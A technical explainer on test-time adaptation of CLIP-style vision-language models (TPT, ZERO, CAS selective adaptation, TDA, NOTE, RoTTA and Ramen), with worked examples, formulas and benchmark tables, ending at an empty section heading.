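Tent minimises the average entropy of the separate predictions, while TPT first averages the predictions across views of the image and then minimises the entropy of the result. Suppose the model predicts "cat" with certainty from one view and "fox" with certainty from another. Each prediction has an entropy of zero, so Tent's loss is already zero. The averaged prediction gives each class a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69. TPT's loss is therefore high when the individual predictions are uncertain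 and also when they disagree, and reducing it pushes them towards the same answer.

Some experimental evidence supports adjusting the prompt. Shu and colleagues compared tuning the prompt, the text encoder, the image encoder and the whole model on CLIP's ResNet-50. They used the best learning rate and number of steps for each, and left out the confidence filter. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain and tuning the image encoder the smallest. They suggest that changing the image encoder distorts the features it learned in training.

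### How the filter changes the average

Suppose a photograph shows a fox in long grass, and zero-shot CLIP takes it for a cat. With six views instead of 64, the (invented) predictions might look like this:

| View | Cat | Fox | Dog | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Head | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Ears and muzzle | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Flank | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
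| Tail and grass | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Grass only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| **Average of all six** | 0.435 | 0.420 | 0.145 | 1.01 |
| **Average of the two most confident** | 0.105 | 0.860 | 0.035 | 0.48 |

Without the filter, "cat" leads "fox" slightly, so a step that reduces the entropy would not reliably favour "fox". Keeping only the two most confident views leaves just the crops that show the head. "Fox" then leads with 0.86, so the gradient step changes the prompt in its favour.

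This doesn't yet correct the prediction, because TPT classifies the original image, not the average. The original image's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "fox" by $\ln(0.65/0.30) = 0.77$, or 0.0077 in cosine similarity at CLIP's scale of 100. One update to the prompt may or may not close that gap.

The example also depends on the model's confident predictions being correct. If the model had given "dog" a probability of 0.97 for the crop of grass, the filter would have kept that crop.

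### Views, filtering and optimisation

Shu and colleagues report that TPT with ViT-B/16 raised average accuracy on the four natural shifts by 3.6 points, to 60.81%. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose 6.9 points to 54.77%. On the ten fine-grained sets, the average rose from 63.58% to 65.10%.

These comparisons use a single template as the baseline. Combining 80 hand-written templates, which takes no work at test time, gave 59.42% on the natural shifts and beat TPT on ImageNet-R (77.65% against 77.06%) and on sketches (48.24% against 47.94%). Measured against this stronger baseline, TPT's gain on the natural shifts falls from 3.6 points to 1.4.

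On the same shifts with ResNet-50, about half of TPT's improvement came from using the filter to discard views. Zero-shot accuracy was 40.69%, and TPT reached 42.28% with all 64 views and 43.89% with the filter. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet-A with ViT-B/16 and varied the share of views kept. They included TPS (test-time prototype shifting), which learns class offsets using the same views, filter and loss.

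| Share of views kept | TPT (%) | TPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.07 | 50.75 |
| 75% | 49.65 | 52.12 |
| 50% | 50.24 | 54.51 |
| 25% | 51.55 | 57.17 |
| 10% | 52.03 | 58.47 |

Keeping only the most confident tenth of the views adds 3.0 points for TPT and 7.7 for TPS. Ranking the views by their highest class probability instead of their entropy works nearly as well, with 51.72% for TPT and 56.89% for TPS.

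TPS's lead over TPT seems to come partly from better class descriptions. In this benchmark, TPS started from descriptions written with GPT-4's help, while TPT started from "a photo of a". At one-fiftieth of the default learning rate, TPT reached 48.09%, barely above the zero-shot 47.87%, while TPS still reached 51.96%. This suggests that the descriptions add a few points before any real adaptation takes place, although TPS may also respond more strongly to small steps.

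Using more views also helps. With a single update step, Huang and colleagues gained 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS by adding views, and accuracy rose almost monotonically. Shu and colleagues had found that accuracy levels off at about 64 views, and that eight were enough to gain more than two points with ResNet-50. How the views are made matters too. Many implementations use AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of an image. Plain crops and flips did better than AugMix on ImageNet-A, by 1.7 points for TPT and 3.5 for TPS, but slightly worse on SUN397, a scene dataset. This may be one reason TPT scored lower on ImageNet-A in this benchmark than in its original paper.

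Then there is the option of optimising for longer:

| Steps per image | TPT (%) | TPT time (s) | TPS (%) | TPS time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.03 | 1,546 | 58.47 | 1,263 |
| 2 | 53.69 | 2,733 | 58.87 | 1,265 |
| 5 | 54.91 | 6,285 | 59.16 | 2,262 |
| 10 | 55.96 | 12,142 | 59.17 | 4,428 |
| 20 | 56.11 | 23,943 | 59.21 | 8,756 |

Going from one step to 20 improves TPT by 4.1 points at about 15 times the running time, and TPS by only 0.7. Huang and colleagues conclude that the evidence matters more than the optimisation. This is clearly right for TPS. The raw gains don't support it for TPT, where 20 steps add more than the filter does and slightly more than the extra views. The argument for evidence over optimisation in TPT rests on running time, because ranking the views by entropy takes almost none.

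Taking larger steps instead of more steps is risky. TPT's accuracy peaked at 52.71% with twice the default learning rate and fell to 47.44%, below zero-shot accuracy, with ten times the default.

### ZERO replaces the gradient step with a vote

Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024), in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, asked what the gradient step contributes. Minimising entropy reinforces the leading class, so the step rarely changes the views' joint prediction and instead pulls the prediction for the original image towards it. A method might therefore as well output the joint prediction directly and skip the tuning.

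They support this with a formal result and with measurements, and the measurements are the stronger evidence. The formal condition is that the leading class's average probability must exceed the amount it drops during the update. Subtracting the drop gives the probability after the update, which a softmax always keeps above zero, so the condition always holds. It guarantees that the leading class stays the same only if the entropy reaches zero, where one class has all the probability. For a single step, the evidence is that minimising entropy had hardly any effect on which class had the highest average probability on ImageNet and the four natural shifts.

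Why should the joint answer be better than the prediction for one image? Farina and colleagues borrow an old result about juries. If $N$ views make independent errors with probability $\epsilon$ on a two-class problem, and $N$ is odd, a majority vote is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,\epsilon^k (1-\epsilon)^{N-k}$$

Voting across views lowers the error if each view is usually right and raises it if each view is usually wrong. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, three views reduce the error to 35% and seven reduce it to 29%. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, seven views raise it to 71%.

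Crops of one photograph are far from independent, however. If the lighting makes a fox look like a cat, it does so in most of the crops. Farina and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error on all five datasets, but in that test they averaged over different photographs of the same class, which are much closer to independent than 64 crops of one photograph.

Averaging is also unreliable because CLIP tends to be overconfident on augmented views. Suppose three views give "fox" probabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.02, with the rest going to "cat". The average favours "cat" by 0.58 to 0.42 because of a single extreme view. ZERO removes this effect by setting the softmax temperature to zero, so that each view that passes the filter counts as one full vote for its top class. "Fox" then wins by two votes to one. In the example with the head of the fox, both remaining views vote "fox", and the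 size of the gap in the original image no longer matters.

On ImageNet-A, Huang and colleagues measured 56.08% accuracy for ZERO, almost exactly what TPT reached after 20 steps. We would expect this if longer tuning mainly makes the prompt's answer agree with the vote. The match may be partly coincidence, since ZERO kept the top 30% of views in this benchmark and TPT kept the top 10%.

ZERO needs no backward pass, and Farina and colleagues report that it is almost 10 times faster than TPT and uses a thirteenth of the memory. Other measurements show a smaller advantage. Huang and colleagues recorded peak memory of 1.78 GiB for ZERO and 3.80 GiB for TPT. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports running times on ImageNet of 5.42 hours for ZERO and 7.76 hours for TPT. Much of the running time evidently depends on the implementation, including how it produces the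 views.

*On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ayed, 2024) introduces a related method, MTA (MeanShift for test-time augmentation), which replaces the fixed cut-off with a weight for each view, called the inlierness score. MTA searches for the point where the weighted image embeddings are densest. The weights and that point depend on each other, so MTA solves for both together and then classifies the resulting embedding. It averaged 60.77% on the benchmark's natural shifts, close to ZERO's 60.93%.

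### Where the views mislead

All these methods assume that confident views are more often right than the original image. The results from Huang and colleagues for ViT-B/16 show where this fails:

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | TPT (%) | TPS (%) | ZERO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts, average | 57.20 | 59.91 | 63.01 | 60.93 |
| Fine-grained sets, average | 63.76 | 64.99 | 65.17 | 64.11 |
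| Pet breeds | 88.20 | 88.17 | 80.68 | 87.30 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.02 | 42.04 | 42.64 | 37.20 |
| ImageNet-C, average | 25.51 | 25.55 | 27.43 | 22.95 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise only | 13.25 | 8.86 | 11.04 | 3.78 |
| ImageNet-C, altered contrast only | 17.09 | 19.40 | 29.84 | 23.46 |

Under Gaussian noise, all three methods do worse than leaving the model alone, and ZERO loses more than two thirds of the zero-shot accuracy. Crops of a noisy picture are still noisy and contain less of the object, so the most confident predictions on them may well be the least trustworthy. ZERO presumably loses the most because its vote replaces the original prediction, while one step of TPT changes it only slightly. On low-contrast images, all three methods help, and TPS gains almost 13 points.

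TPS's drop of 7.5 points on pet breeds is probably due partly to its different class descriptions and partly to the update, but the table does not show how much of the drop comes from each. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar weakness in prompt tuning, and attributes some of its errors to overconfident wrong outputs that then spoil the optimisation of the prompt.

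### Selective adaptation

Averages hide what happens to single images. Jiang and colleagues compared the predictions before and after adaptation and sorted the outcomes into three types:

- A **beneficial** adaptation turns a wrong prediction into a correct one.
- A **harmful** adaptation turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.
- A **negligible** adaptation leaves a correct prediction correct or a wrong one wrong.

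Negligible cases are described as unchanged predictions, but their definition also covers an image that moves from one wrong class to another. With TPT, negligible and harmful cases together made up more than 90% of the images in both ImageNet and EuroSAT. Across 15 datasets, beneficial cases typically made up about 5% of images or less.

Accuracy after adaptation equals zero-shot accuracy plus the share of images that adaptation corrects, minus the share it makes wrong. In their runs, TPT raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.72% to 68.88%, so the two shares differ by 2.16 points. If adaptation corrects 5% of the images, it must make about 2.8% wrong. A selector that could perfectly identify the corrected images without labels, and adapt only those, would then reach about 71.7%.

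Jiang and colleagues propose a score called cross-augmentation similarity (CAS). It uses TPT's views and filter, and measures how far the kept views agree with the original image:

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \cos\!\big(p^{(i)}, p^{(0)}\big)\; \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = \hat y_0]}{\sum_{j \in S} \cos\!\big(p^{(j)}, p^{(0)}\big)}$$

Here $p^{(0)}$ is the vector of class probabilities for the original image, $\hat y_0$ is its predicted class, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if view $i$ has the same predicted class and 0 otherwise. The method adapts if CAS is below a threshold and otherwise outputs the zero-shot prediction. For the fox in the grass, the predicted class is "cat" for the original image and "fox" for both kept views, so CAS is 0 and the method adapts.

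The cosine terms are meant to detect images whose views agree on the class but differ in their probabilities. They cannot do this when all the kept views agree, because the numerator then equals the denominator and the score is 1 whatever the probabilities are. The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix divides by the number of agreeing views instead. If three of six views agree and have a cosine of 0.95, and the other three disagree and have a cosine of 0.30, the formula gives a score of 0.76 and the pseudo-code gives 0.95.

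### What the two metrics measure

Jiang and colleagues evaluate such scores in two ways. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen negligible or harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen beneficial one, so guessing gives 50%. The other metric is the average accuracy over all possible skip ratios $s$, where the skip ratio is the share of images that the method doesn't adapt:

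$$\text{AEP} = \int_0^1 \text{acc}(s)\; 2(1-s)\, ds$$

The factor $2(1-s)$ gives more weight to low skip ratios. The name stands for "accuracy expectation with triangular prior".

They compare CAS with random skipping and with two scores from research on detecting images that lie outside a model's training data. Energy is computed from all the class scores together, and MCM (maximum concept matching) from how well the image matches its best class description. The figures below are for TPT with ViT-B/16, averaged over ImageNet and its four natural shifts:

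| Score | AUC (%) | AEP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random skipping | 50.25 | 61.31 |
| Energy | 57.16 | 61.62 |
| MCM | 60.88 | 61.66 |
| Highest class probability | 66.79 | 61.73 |
| Number of kept views that agree | 89.14 | 62.44 |
| CAS | 89.42 | 62.44 |

A plain count of agreeing views does essentially as well as CAS, which fits the observation about unanimous views. The comparison with Energy and MCM is lopsided because both use only one prediction for the original image, while CAS uses the augmented views that TPT will learn from.

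AEP has a narrow range by construction. A useless score skips images at random, so accuracy falls in a straight line from the adapted to the zero-shot level. With AEP's weighting, that score still gets the zero-shot accuracy plus two thirds of the gain from adaptation.

### How much accuracy does skipping gain?

An AUC near 90% does not necessarily mean that CAS can tell good adaptations from bad ones, because negligible cases vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, adaptation benefits 50, harms 30 and has a negligible effect on 920. A score that puts all the negligible cases at the top and orders the other 80 at random cannot separate harm from benefit, yet its AUC is $(920 + 15)/950$, or 98.4%. An operator could use this score to skip 92% of the adaptations, and accuracy would be exactly the same as with full adaptation.

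Part of CAS's high AUC for ZERO follows directly from how the vote works. If four of the six kept views give the same prediction as the original image, the vote cannot change that prediction, so the case is necessarily negligible. As expected, CAS has a higher average AUC for ZERO (92.62%) than for TPT (89.42%).

The measured accuracies are a better test. When Jiang and colleagues skipped 85% of the adaptations on ImageNet, they obtained these results:

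| Method | Adapting every image (%) | Skipping 85% (%) | Time before (h) | Time after (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 68.88 | 69.03 | 7.76 | 2.55 |
| R-TPT, a variant that resists adversarial images | 69.36 | 69.43 | 6.73 | 2.40 |
| STS, which tunes only a few parameters | 68.83 | 69.20 | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| ZERO | 69.28 | 69.32 | 5.42 | 4.96 |

The gains range from 0.04 to 0.37 points. TPT gains 0.15 points, or a net 75 more of the 50,000 images classified correctly, while a perfect selector might gain almost three points. Histograms in the same paper show harmful cases mostly at high scores, alongside cases where adaptation has a negligible effect, which would mean that CAS can filter out some harm. If so, it must also skip enough beneficial cases to cancel most of that advantage.

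A higher AUC does not always mean a more useful rule, and pet breeds are the clearest example. With TPT on this dataset, CAS had an AUC of 95.61% and random skipping had 55.59%, but random skipping had the higher AEP (87.60% against 87.30%). TPT tends to lower accuracy on pet breeds, so a rule that preserves TPT's results also preserves this loss, while random skipping avoids some of it. Random skipping also beat CAS on aircraft, and Energy beat CAS on Caltech101 and EuroSAT.

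Selective adaptation does save time, at least for methods with a slow update. Running CLIP on 64 views of every ImageNet picture took 1.65 hours, and the remaining 6.1 hours of TPT went mostly to tuning. Skipping 85% of that leaves about 0.9 hours, which together with the views gives nearly the 2.55 hours that Jiang and colleagues measured. The views can't be skipped, because CAS needs them to decide which images to adapt. They could probably take less time, though, since the AUC and AEP stayed almost the same with considerably fewer views. Selection saves little time for ZERO, because once the views have been processed, counting the votes is about as fast as computing the score.

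Jiang and colleagues also argue that the need for adaptation depends mostly on the image, not the method. They point out that TPT, R-TPT, STS and ZERO have the same effect, beneficial or not, on more than 90% of images. But if two methods each helped 5% of images, independently of each other, their effects would still match on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of images. To support the argument, the figure would have to be well above that or count only the beneficial cases.

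None of these rules can correct most of CLIP's errors. About a third of its zero-shot predictions on ImageNet are wrong, and TPT corrects perhaps one in seven of those. In many of the remaining cases, CLIP predicts the same wrong class across views. CAS rightly skips these images, since CLIP would only make the same mistake on more crops.

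## How can past images be chosen when the stream mixes several domains?

Earlier images in the stream can provide information that crops of a single photograph can't, such as how sketches generally differ from photographs. An online method can keep some of these images in a memory, but it then needs one rule for what to store and another for what to use when a new image arrives. The first work on memories for TTA focused mostly on what to store, which is reasonable as long as the stream contains one domain at a time.

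### TDA stores a few confident images per class

Karmanov, Guan and colleagues introduced TDA (training-free dynamic adapter) in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. TDA never changes CLIP's weights. It stores image embeddings by pseudo-label, up to three per class. When a class is full, a new image replaces the stored one with the highest entropy, but only if the new image's entropy is lower. As the stream goes on, the stored set therefore shifts toward images that CLIP classifies more confidently.

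To classify a new image with embedding $z$, TDA starts from the zero-shot scores. Each stored embedding $q$ then adds

$$a\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda(1 - z \cdot q)\big)$$

to the score of its class. The constant $a$ sets how much the memory counts, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly a stored image loses influence as it becomes less similar. With $\lambda = 5$, an image with a cosine similarity of 0.9 adds $0.61a$ and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds $0.22a$.

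TDA also has a negative store, which holds up to two images per class whose predictions are moderately uncertain (an entropy between 0.2 and 0.5). The model may not be able to tell "cat" from "fox" for such an image, but it can usually rule out "aeroplane". TDA separates the classes with a probability above 0.03 from the rest and uses this split to adjust the scores of similar images. The paper is confusing about the direction of the adjustment. The text calls the classes above 0.03 the negative labels, but the two minus signs in the printed formulas cancel, so the formulas raise the scores of those classes. This has the same effect as lowering all the other scores, which fits the stated aim of ruling classes out.

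On ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, either of TDA's stores alone added 1.0 percentage point to the zero-shot accuracy of 59.81%, and using both raised it to 61.35%. TDA took 16 minutes to run, compared with 12 minutes for plain CLIP and almost 13 hours for TPT. With ViT-B/16, TDA averaged 63.89% on the four natural distribution shifts, compared with 59.42% for CLIP with 80 prompt templates.

Karmanov and colleagues ran each dataset separately, so TDA's three places per class only held images from one domain at a time. In a mixed stream, ranking images by entropy probably favours the easiest domain. CLIP with ViT-B/16 correctly classifies 57.0% of CIFAR-100-C images with changed brightness but only 19.7% of those with Gaussian noise, so the most confident images of a class are likely to be bright and otherwise clean. TDA would then compare noisy images mostly with clean ones.

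### NOTE and RoTTA balance the classes

Neighbouring images in a real stream are often alike. A camera on a motorway records one vehicle after another, and a batch of these can bias the model towards "car". In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on error using CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-18. Tent reduced the error from 42.3% to 18.8% when the images came in random order, but raised it to 76.4% when images of the same class tended to arrive together.

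NOTE adapts to a memory of 64 images instead of the incoming batch. It stores every image until the memory is full. After that, a new image predicted as any class other than the one with the most stored images replaces a random member of that largest class. A new image predicted as the largest class enters with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of images of that class in memory and $n$ is the number seen so far, and replaces one of the $m$. For example, if "cat" is the largest class, with 16 images stored and 800 seen, the next "cat" image has a 2% chance of entering. This rule, called reservoir sampling, is meant to give early and late images of the class about the same chance of being in the memory.

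After every 64 images, NOTE takes one entropy-minimisation step on the images in its memory. It also uses a modified batch normalisation that keeps the training statistics and corrects them only when an image deviates strongly from them. With both components, the error was 21.1% on the class-ordered stream and 20.1% in random order, so the order no longer mattered much.

Most of the memory's benefit came from spreading the sample over time, and balancing the classes contributed little. With the same normalisation, reservoir sampling that ignored the predictions had an error of 20.5% on the class-ordered CIFAR-10-C stream, slightly lower than the full method's. On CIFAR-100-C, its error was 48.2%, against 47.0% for the full method.

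An even spread over time becomes a disadvantage once the domain changes, because much of the memory then shows the old one. Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, therefore included age in the rule for their method, RoTTA. It also balances 64 images by predicted class, but gives each a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/64}} + \frac{H}{\ln C}$$

where $A$ is the number of images that have arrived since and $H$ is the entropy. When RoTTA needs room in a class, it drops the image with the highest score. Age can add at most 0.5 to the score and entropy up to 1, so a confident old image can outlast an uncertain new one. An image that is 64 images old and has 10% of the maximum entropy scores 0.83, while a new one with 40% of the maximum scores 0.90.

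RoTTA trains the model to agree with a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes very slowly, rather than to minimise entropy. The teacher classifies a lightly altered version of each stored image, and the adapted model learns to give the same answer on a heavily altered version. Older images count for less in this loss.

Yuan and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-100-C, with 15 corruptions one after another and images of the same class close together. RoTTA reduced the average error to 35.0%, from 46.4% for the unadapted ResNeXt-29. NOTE's error rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last. When Yuan and colleagues kept RoTTA's memory but replaced its teacher with entropy minimisation, the error reached 95.0%, so a balanced memory was not enough to prevent collapse as entropy updates accumulated. The memory still contributed to RoTTA's performance, because without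 it the error was 46.3%, about the same as the unadapted model's.

RoTTA favors recent images on the assumption that they resemble the next one. *BP-TTA* (2026) argues that when domains change often, a batch made up entirely of stored images is out of date. It instead starts from the incoming batch, drops surplus images of the common classes, and uses memory only to supply images of missing classes. This doesn't help if the incoming batch itself mixes sketches, photographs and doodles.

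### One shared model has to compromise

In a fully mixed stream, each batch contains images from several domains, and the gradient is an average over all of them. Suppose the best value for one of the model's scales is $w_d$ in domain $d$, and that the loss there is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w_d)^2$. If domain $d$ makes up a share $\pi_d$ of the stream, the average loss is lowest at

$$w = \sum_d \pi_d\, w_d$$

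If noisy images would do best with a scale of 0.8 and foggy ones with 1.2, adapting to an even mixture gives a scale of 1.0. If the scale started at 1.0, it doesn't change, although adapting to either domain alone would have helped. With 70% noisy images, the scale settles at 0.92, which helps the noisy images less than 0.8 would and is worse than no adaptation for the foggy ones.

A confidence filter or a class-balanced memory doesn't remove this problem, because all images still share one set of weights. Real domains don't always conflict, though. Gaussian noise and shot noise probably require similar changes, so averaging over them should do little harm.

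Bao and colleagues say TTA methods lose accuracy on mixed streams because of this averaging. They compared ten methods on the same data, with the domains either separate or interleaved. Most did worse on the interleaved stream. Recent methods designed for CLIP lost the most accuracy, while RoTTA lost relatively little.

The main exception was DomainNet, where mixing the domains helped Tent and SAR. Class proportions differ between its domains, so a single domain can bias the model towards that domain's common classes, and mixing evens out the proportions. Bao and colleagues support this explanation with NOTE, which already balances its predictions and lost accuracy when they mixed the domains. A mixed stream can therefore reduce class bias, even though it makes specialisation harder.

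### How Ramen builds a support set

Ramen gives every test image its own adapted weights. For each class, it keeps a queue of the last $K$ images that zero-shot CLIP assigned to that class, and it searches these queues for images that resemble the current one. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), a follow-up to RoTTA, had already used such queues, but it drew its training batches from them at random.

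For each new image, Ramen does the following:

1. Compute the image's embedding $z_i$, its pseudo-label and the gradient $g_i$ of its entropy with respect to the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers.
2. Add the embedding and the gradient to the queue for the pseudo-label, and drop the oldest entry if the queue is full.
3. From each queue, retrieve the $k$ embeddings most similar to $z_i$. With $C$ classes, this gives a support set of up to $Ck$ images.
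4. Add up their stored gradients, each multiplied by a weight $\alpha_{ij}$, and make one update.
5. Classify the image with the new weights, then restore the original ones.

The weight of stored image $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \exp(-H_j)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

where $H_j$ is its entropy. A confident image counts for more, and so does a close one. The sharpness $\lambda$ was 5 in three of the four main experiments.

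Searching within each class makes similarity useful for finding images from the same domain. Across the whole memory, the images most similar to a sketch of a fox might well be other pictures of foxes, whatever their style. The images in the "cat" queue are all predicted to show cats, so differences in style should have more influence on the ranking. Taking the same number of images from each queue also keeps the support set balanced by predicted class.

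The reset in step 5 prevents errors from building up in the weights. It also makes the stored gradients reusable, because a gradient is valid only for the weights at which the model computed it, and Ramen returns to the same weights after every image. If its updates accumulated, older gradients would no longer match the current weights.

TDA also gives similar images more influence, so its predictions depend on the current image. But it compares every image with the same small store and leaves the encoder unchanged, while Ramen searches a much larger memory and changes how the encoder processes the image.

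### A toy stream with two classes and two domains

Suppose the classes are "cat" and "fox", and the stream mixes sketches with foggy photographs. Each queue holds three images, and Ramen retrieves two from each. The new image is a sketch of a fox that zero-shot CLIP classifies as a cat, so it enters the "cat" queue. The table gives invented values, including the gradient for a single scale in the encoder.

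| Stored image | Queue | Distance to new image | Entropy | Gradient | Weight if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new sketch itself | cat | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.549 |
| Older sketch | cat | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.135 |
| Foggy photograph | cat | 0.7 | 0.1 | +0.5 | not retrieved |
| Older sketch | fox | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.091 |
| Foggy photograph | fox | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.6 | 0.041 |
| Foggy photograph | fox | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.4 | not retrieved |

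The average gradient over all six images is +0.08, so a shared model would lower the scale, even though the sketches need a higher one. Ramen's weighted sum is $-0.055 - 0.054 - 0.045 + 0.024 = -0.13$, so it raises the scale. If a foggy photograph came next, Ramen would retrieve mostly foggy images and could lower the same scale.

One foggy photograph got into the support set because the "fox" queue had only one sketch, but the photograph's distance from the new image gave it a small weight. The weights also partly undo the class balance. Each queue supplied two images, but the "cat" images have 84% of the total weight, mostly because the new image is itself included at a distance of zero. With hundreds of retrieved images, a single image would matter far less.

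Choosing past images from the right domain doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. If the new sketch shows a fox but the model currently predicts "cat", the sketch's own gradient still pushes the model towards "cat". Adaptation corrects the prediction only if the update from the other sketches makes the fox's features clearer and outweighs that push.

### A theorem about which features gain importance

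Bao and colleagues also use their simplified model, with two classes and one normalisation layer, to analyse what a single entropy step does to individual features. Each normalised feature $v_h$ has a scale $\gamma_h$, which starts at 1, and a shift, which starts at 0. They define the importance of feature $h$ as its share of the total scale:

$$r_h = \frac{|\gamma_h|}{\sum_{l=1}^{D} |\gamma_l|}$$

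With $D$ features, each starts with an importance of $1/D$. Let $\delta_h = t_{1h} - t_{0h}$ be the difference between the two text embeddings along feature $h$. At the starting weights, the gap between the class scores is $\sum_l \delta_l v_l$. Combining this with the two-class entropy gradient gives, for one image,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma_h} = -p_0p_1\,\delta_h v_h \sum_{l=1}^{D} \delta_l v_l$$

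The theorem averages this over the support set and takes one gradient descent step of size $\eta$, small enough that no scale changes sign. If the features are also uncorrelated, so that the terms with $l \neq h$ average to zero, the result is

$$r_h = \frac{1 + \eta\,\delta_h^2 M_h}{D + \eta \sum_{l=1}^{D} \delta_l^2 M_l}, \qquad M_h = \mathbb{E}\big[p_0p_1 v_h^2\big]$$

The general version keeps the correlations and replaces the $M_h$ with a matrix. In the simple version, every scale with a nonzero $\delta_h^2 M_h$ grows, and a feature gains importance if its $\delta_h^2 M_h$ is above average. An above-average value requires the class descriptions to differ along the feature and the images to have large values of it, especially the images the model is uncertain about.

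A feature that tells cats from foxes should satisfy both conditions, but in a mixed stream a feature that tells sketches from photographs can satisfy them too. Suppose the features are shape, with $\delta^2 = 1$ and $M = 0.2$, and line style, with $\delta^2 = 0.5$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $M = 0.02$ for style, the importance of shape rises from 0.5 to 0.523. If mixing the domains raises $M$ for style to 0.6, the importance of shape instead falls from 0.5 to 0.489, so the step makes the model rely more on the domain and less on the object.

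Bao and colleagues conclude that selecting images from one domain makes $M_h$ smaller for the domain's features and so suppresses them. This follows only if $M_h$ measures variation, as they assume when they interpret it. But $M_h$ is defined as the average of a square with no mean subtracted, so a feature that is large and constant also has a large $M_h$. For example, if a feature equals 2 in every sketch and 0 in every photograph, and $p_0p_1$ is 0.2 throughout, $M_h$ is 0.4 for an even mixture, 0 for photographs alone, and 0.8 for sketches alone. For a new sketch, selecting only sketches would amplify this feature more than the mixture does.

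The theorem also differs from the method in assuming ordinary gradient descent. The experiments use SignSGD, which takes only the direction from the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. With uncorrelated features, no scale has a positive gradient, so SignSGD would raise every scale that has a nonzero gradient by the same amount. If all the gradients are nonzero, the scales' relative importance would not change. Any reweighting would have to come from correlations between features, the many layers of a real encoder or having more than two classes. The theorem helps explain how entropy minimisation can strengthen a domain feature, but the main evidence for Ramen's selection rule is experimental.

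### Accuracy on mixed streams

Bao and colleagues interleaved the 15 corruptions at random in three datasets and the six styles in DomainNet. They measured accuracy (%) for each domain and averaged it across domains:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-C, ViT-L/14 | DomainNet, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one template | 59.0 | 35.8 | 39.6 | 54.0 |
| Zero-shot, seven templates | 61.3 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
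| TDA | 61.9 | 37.5 | 42.7 | 56.0 |
| Tent | 66.9 | 41.2 | 46.7 | 55.7 |
| NOTE | 67.1 | 41.4 | 46.6 | 56.5 |
| SAR | 69.1 | 42.7 | 46.6 | 56.2 |
| RoTTA | 71.4 | 41.1 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
| Ramen | 72.7 | 46.1 | 49.2 | 57.1 |

Ramen had the highest average on all four. Its clearest lead was on CIFAR-100-C, where it beat SAR, the next best method, by 3.4 points. Repeated runs of Ramen had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison was also fair to the baselines, because Bao and colleagues tuned them separately for mixed and single-domain streams but used the same settings for Ramen in both.

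All the adaptation methods in the table use seven templates, so the second row is the proper baseline. Ramen gains 9.0 points over it on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 10.3 over plain CLIP. The choice of baseline matters more on DomainNet, where the templates alone account for 1.6 of the 3.1 points Ramen gains over plain CLIP.

TDA, which doesn't update the encoder, gained at most 1.1 points over the seven templates, while Tent, which has no memory, gained about four or five points on each corruption set. Updating the normalisation layers evidently matters a great deal for corruptions and must account for much of Ramen's advantage over TDA.

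Ramen's average lead over RoTTA does not hold for every corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, Ramen reached 61.0% accuracy under Gaussian noise, against 53.1% for RoTTA and 38.6% for the unadapted model. RoTTA was better on six of the other corruptions, including altered contrast, where it reached 82.9% against Ramen's 79.8%. It also did better on altered contrast in CIFAR-100-C, so a model shared by all domains can still do well on some of them.

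DomainNet has the largest changes in style, yet Ramen gained only 1.5 points there over the unadapted model with the same templates, and 0.6 over NOTE. Almost half of the 1.5 points came from doodles, where accuracy rose from 13.3% to 17.6%. On real photographs it rose from 82.3% to 82.4%. The normalisation layers may be the wrong place to adapt to a change of style, as they may be for the natural shifts in Huang and colleagues' benchmark.

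Ramen also worked with CLIP's ResNet-101, which has batch normalisation. On mixed CIFAR-100-C images it reached 29.9%, compared with 21.2% for the unadapted model and 28.2% for WATT-S, which averages the weights of several adapted models. WATT-S is far slower and needed almost 19 hours for the same dataset with ViT-B/16.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

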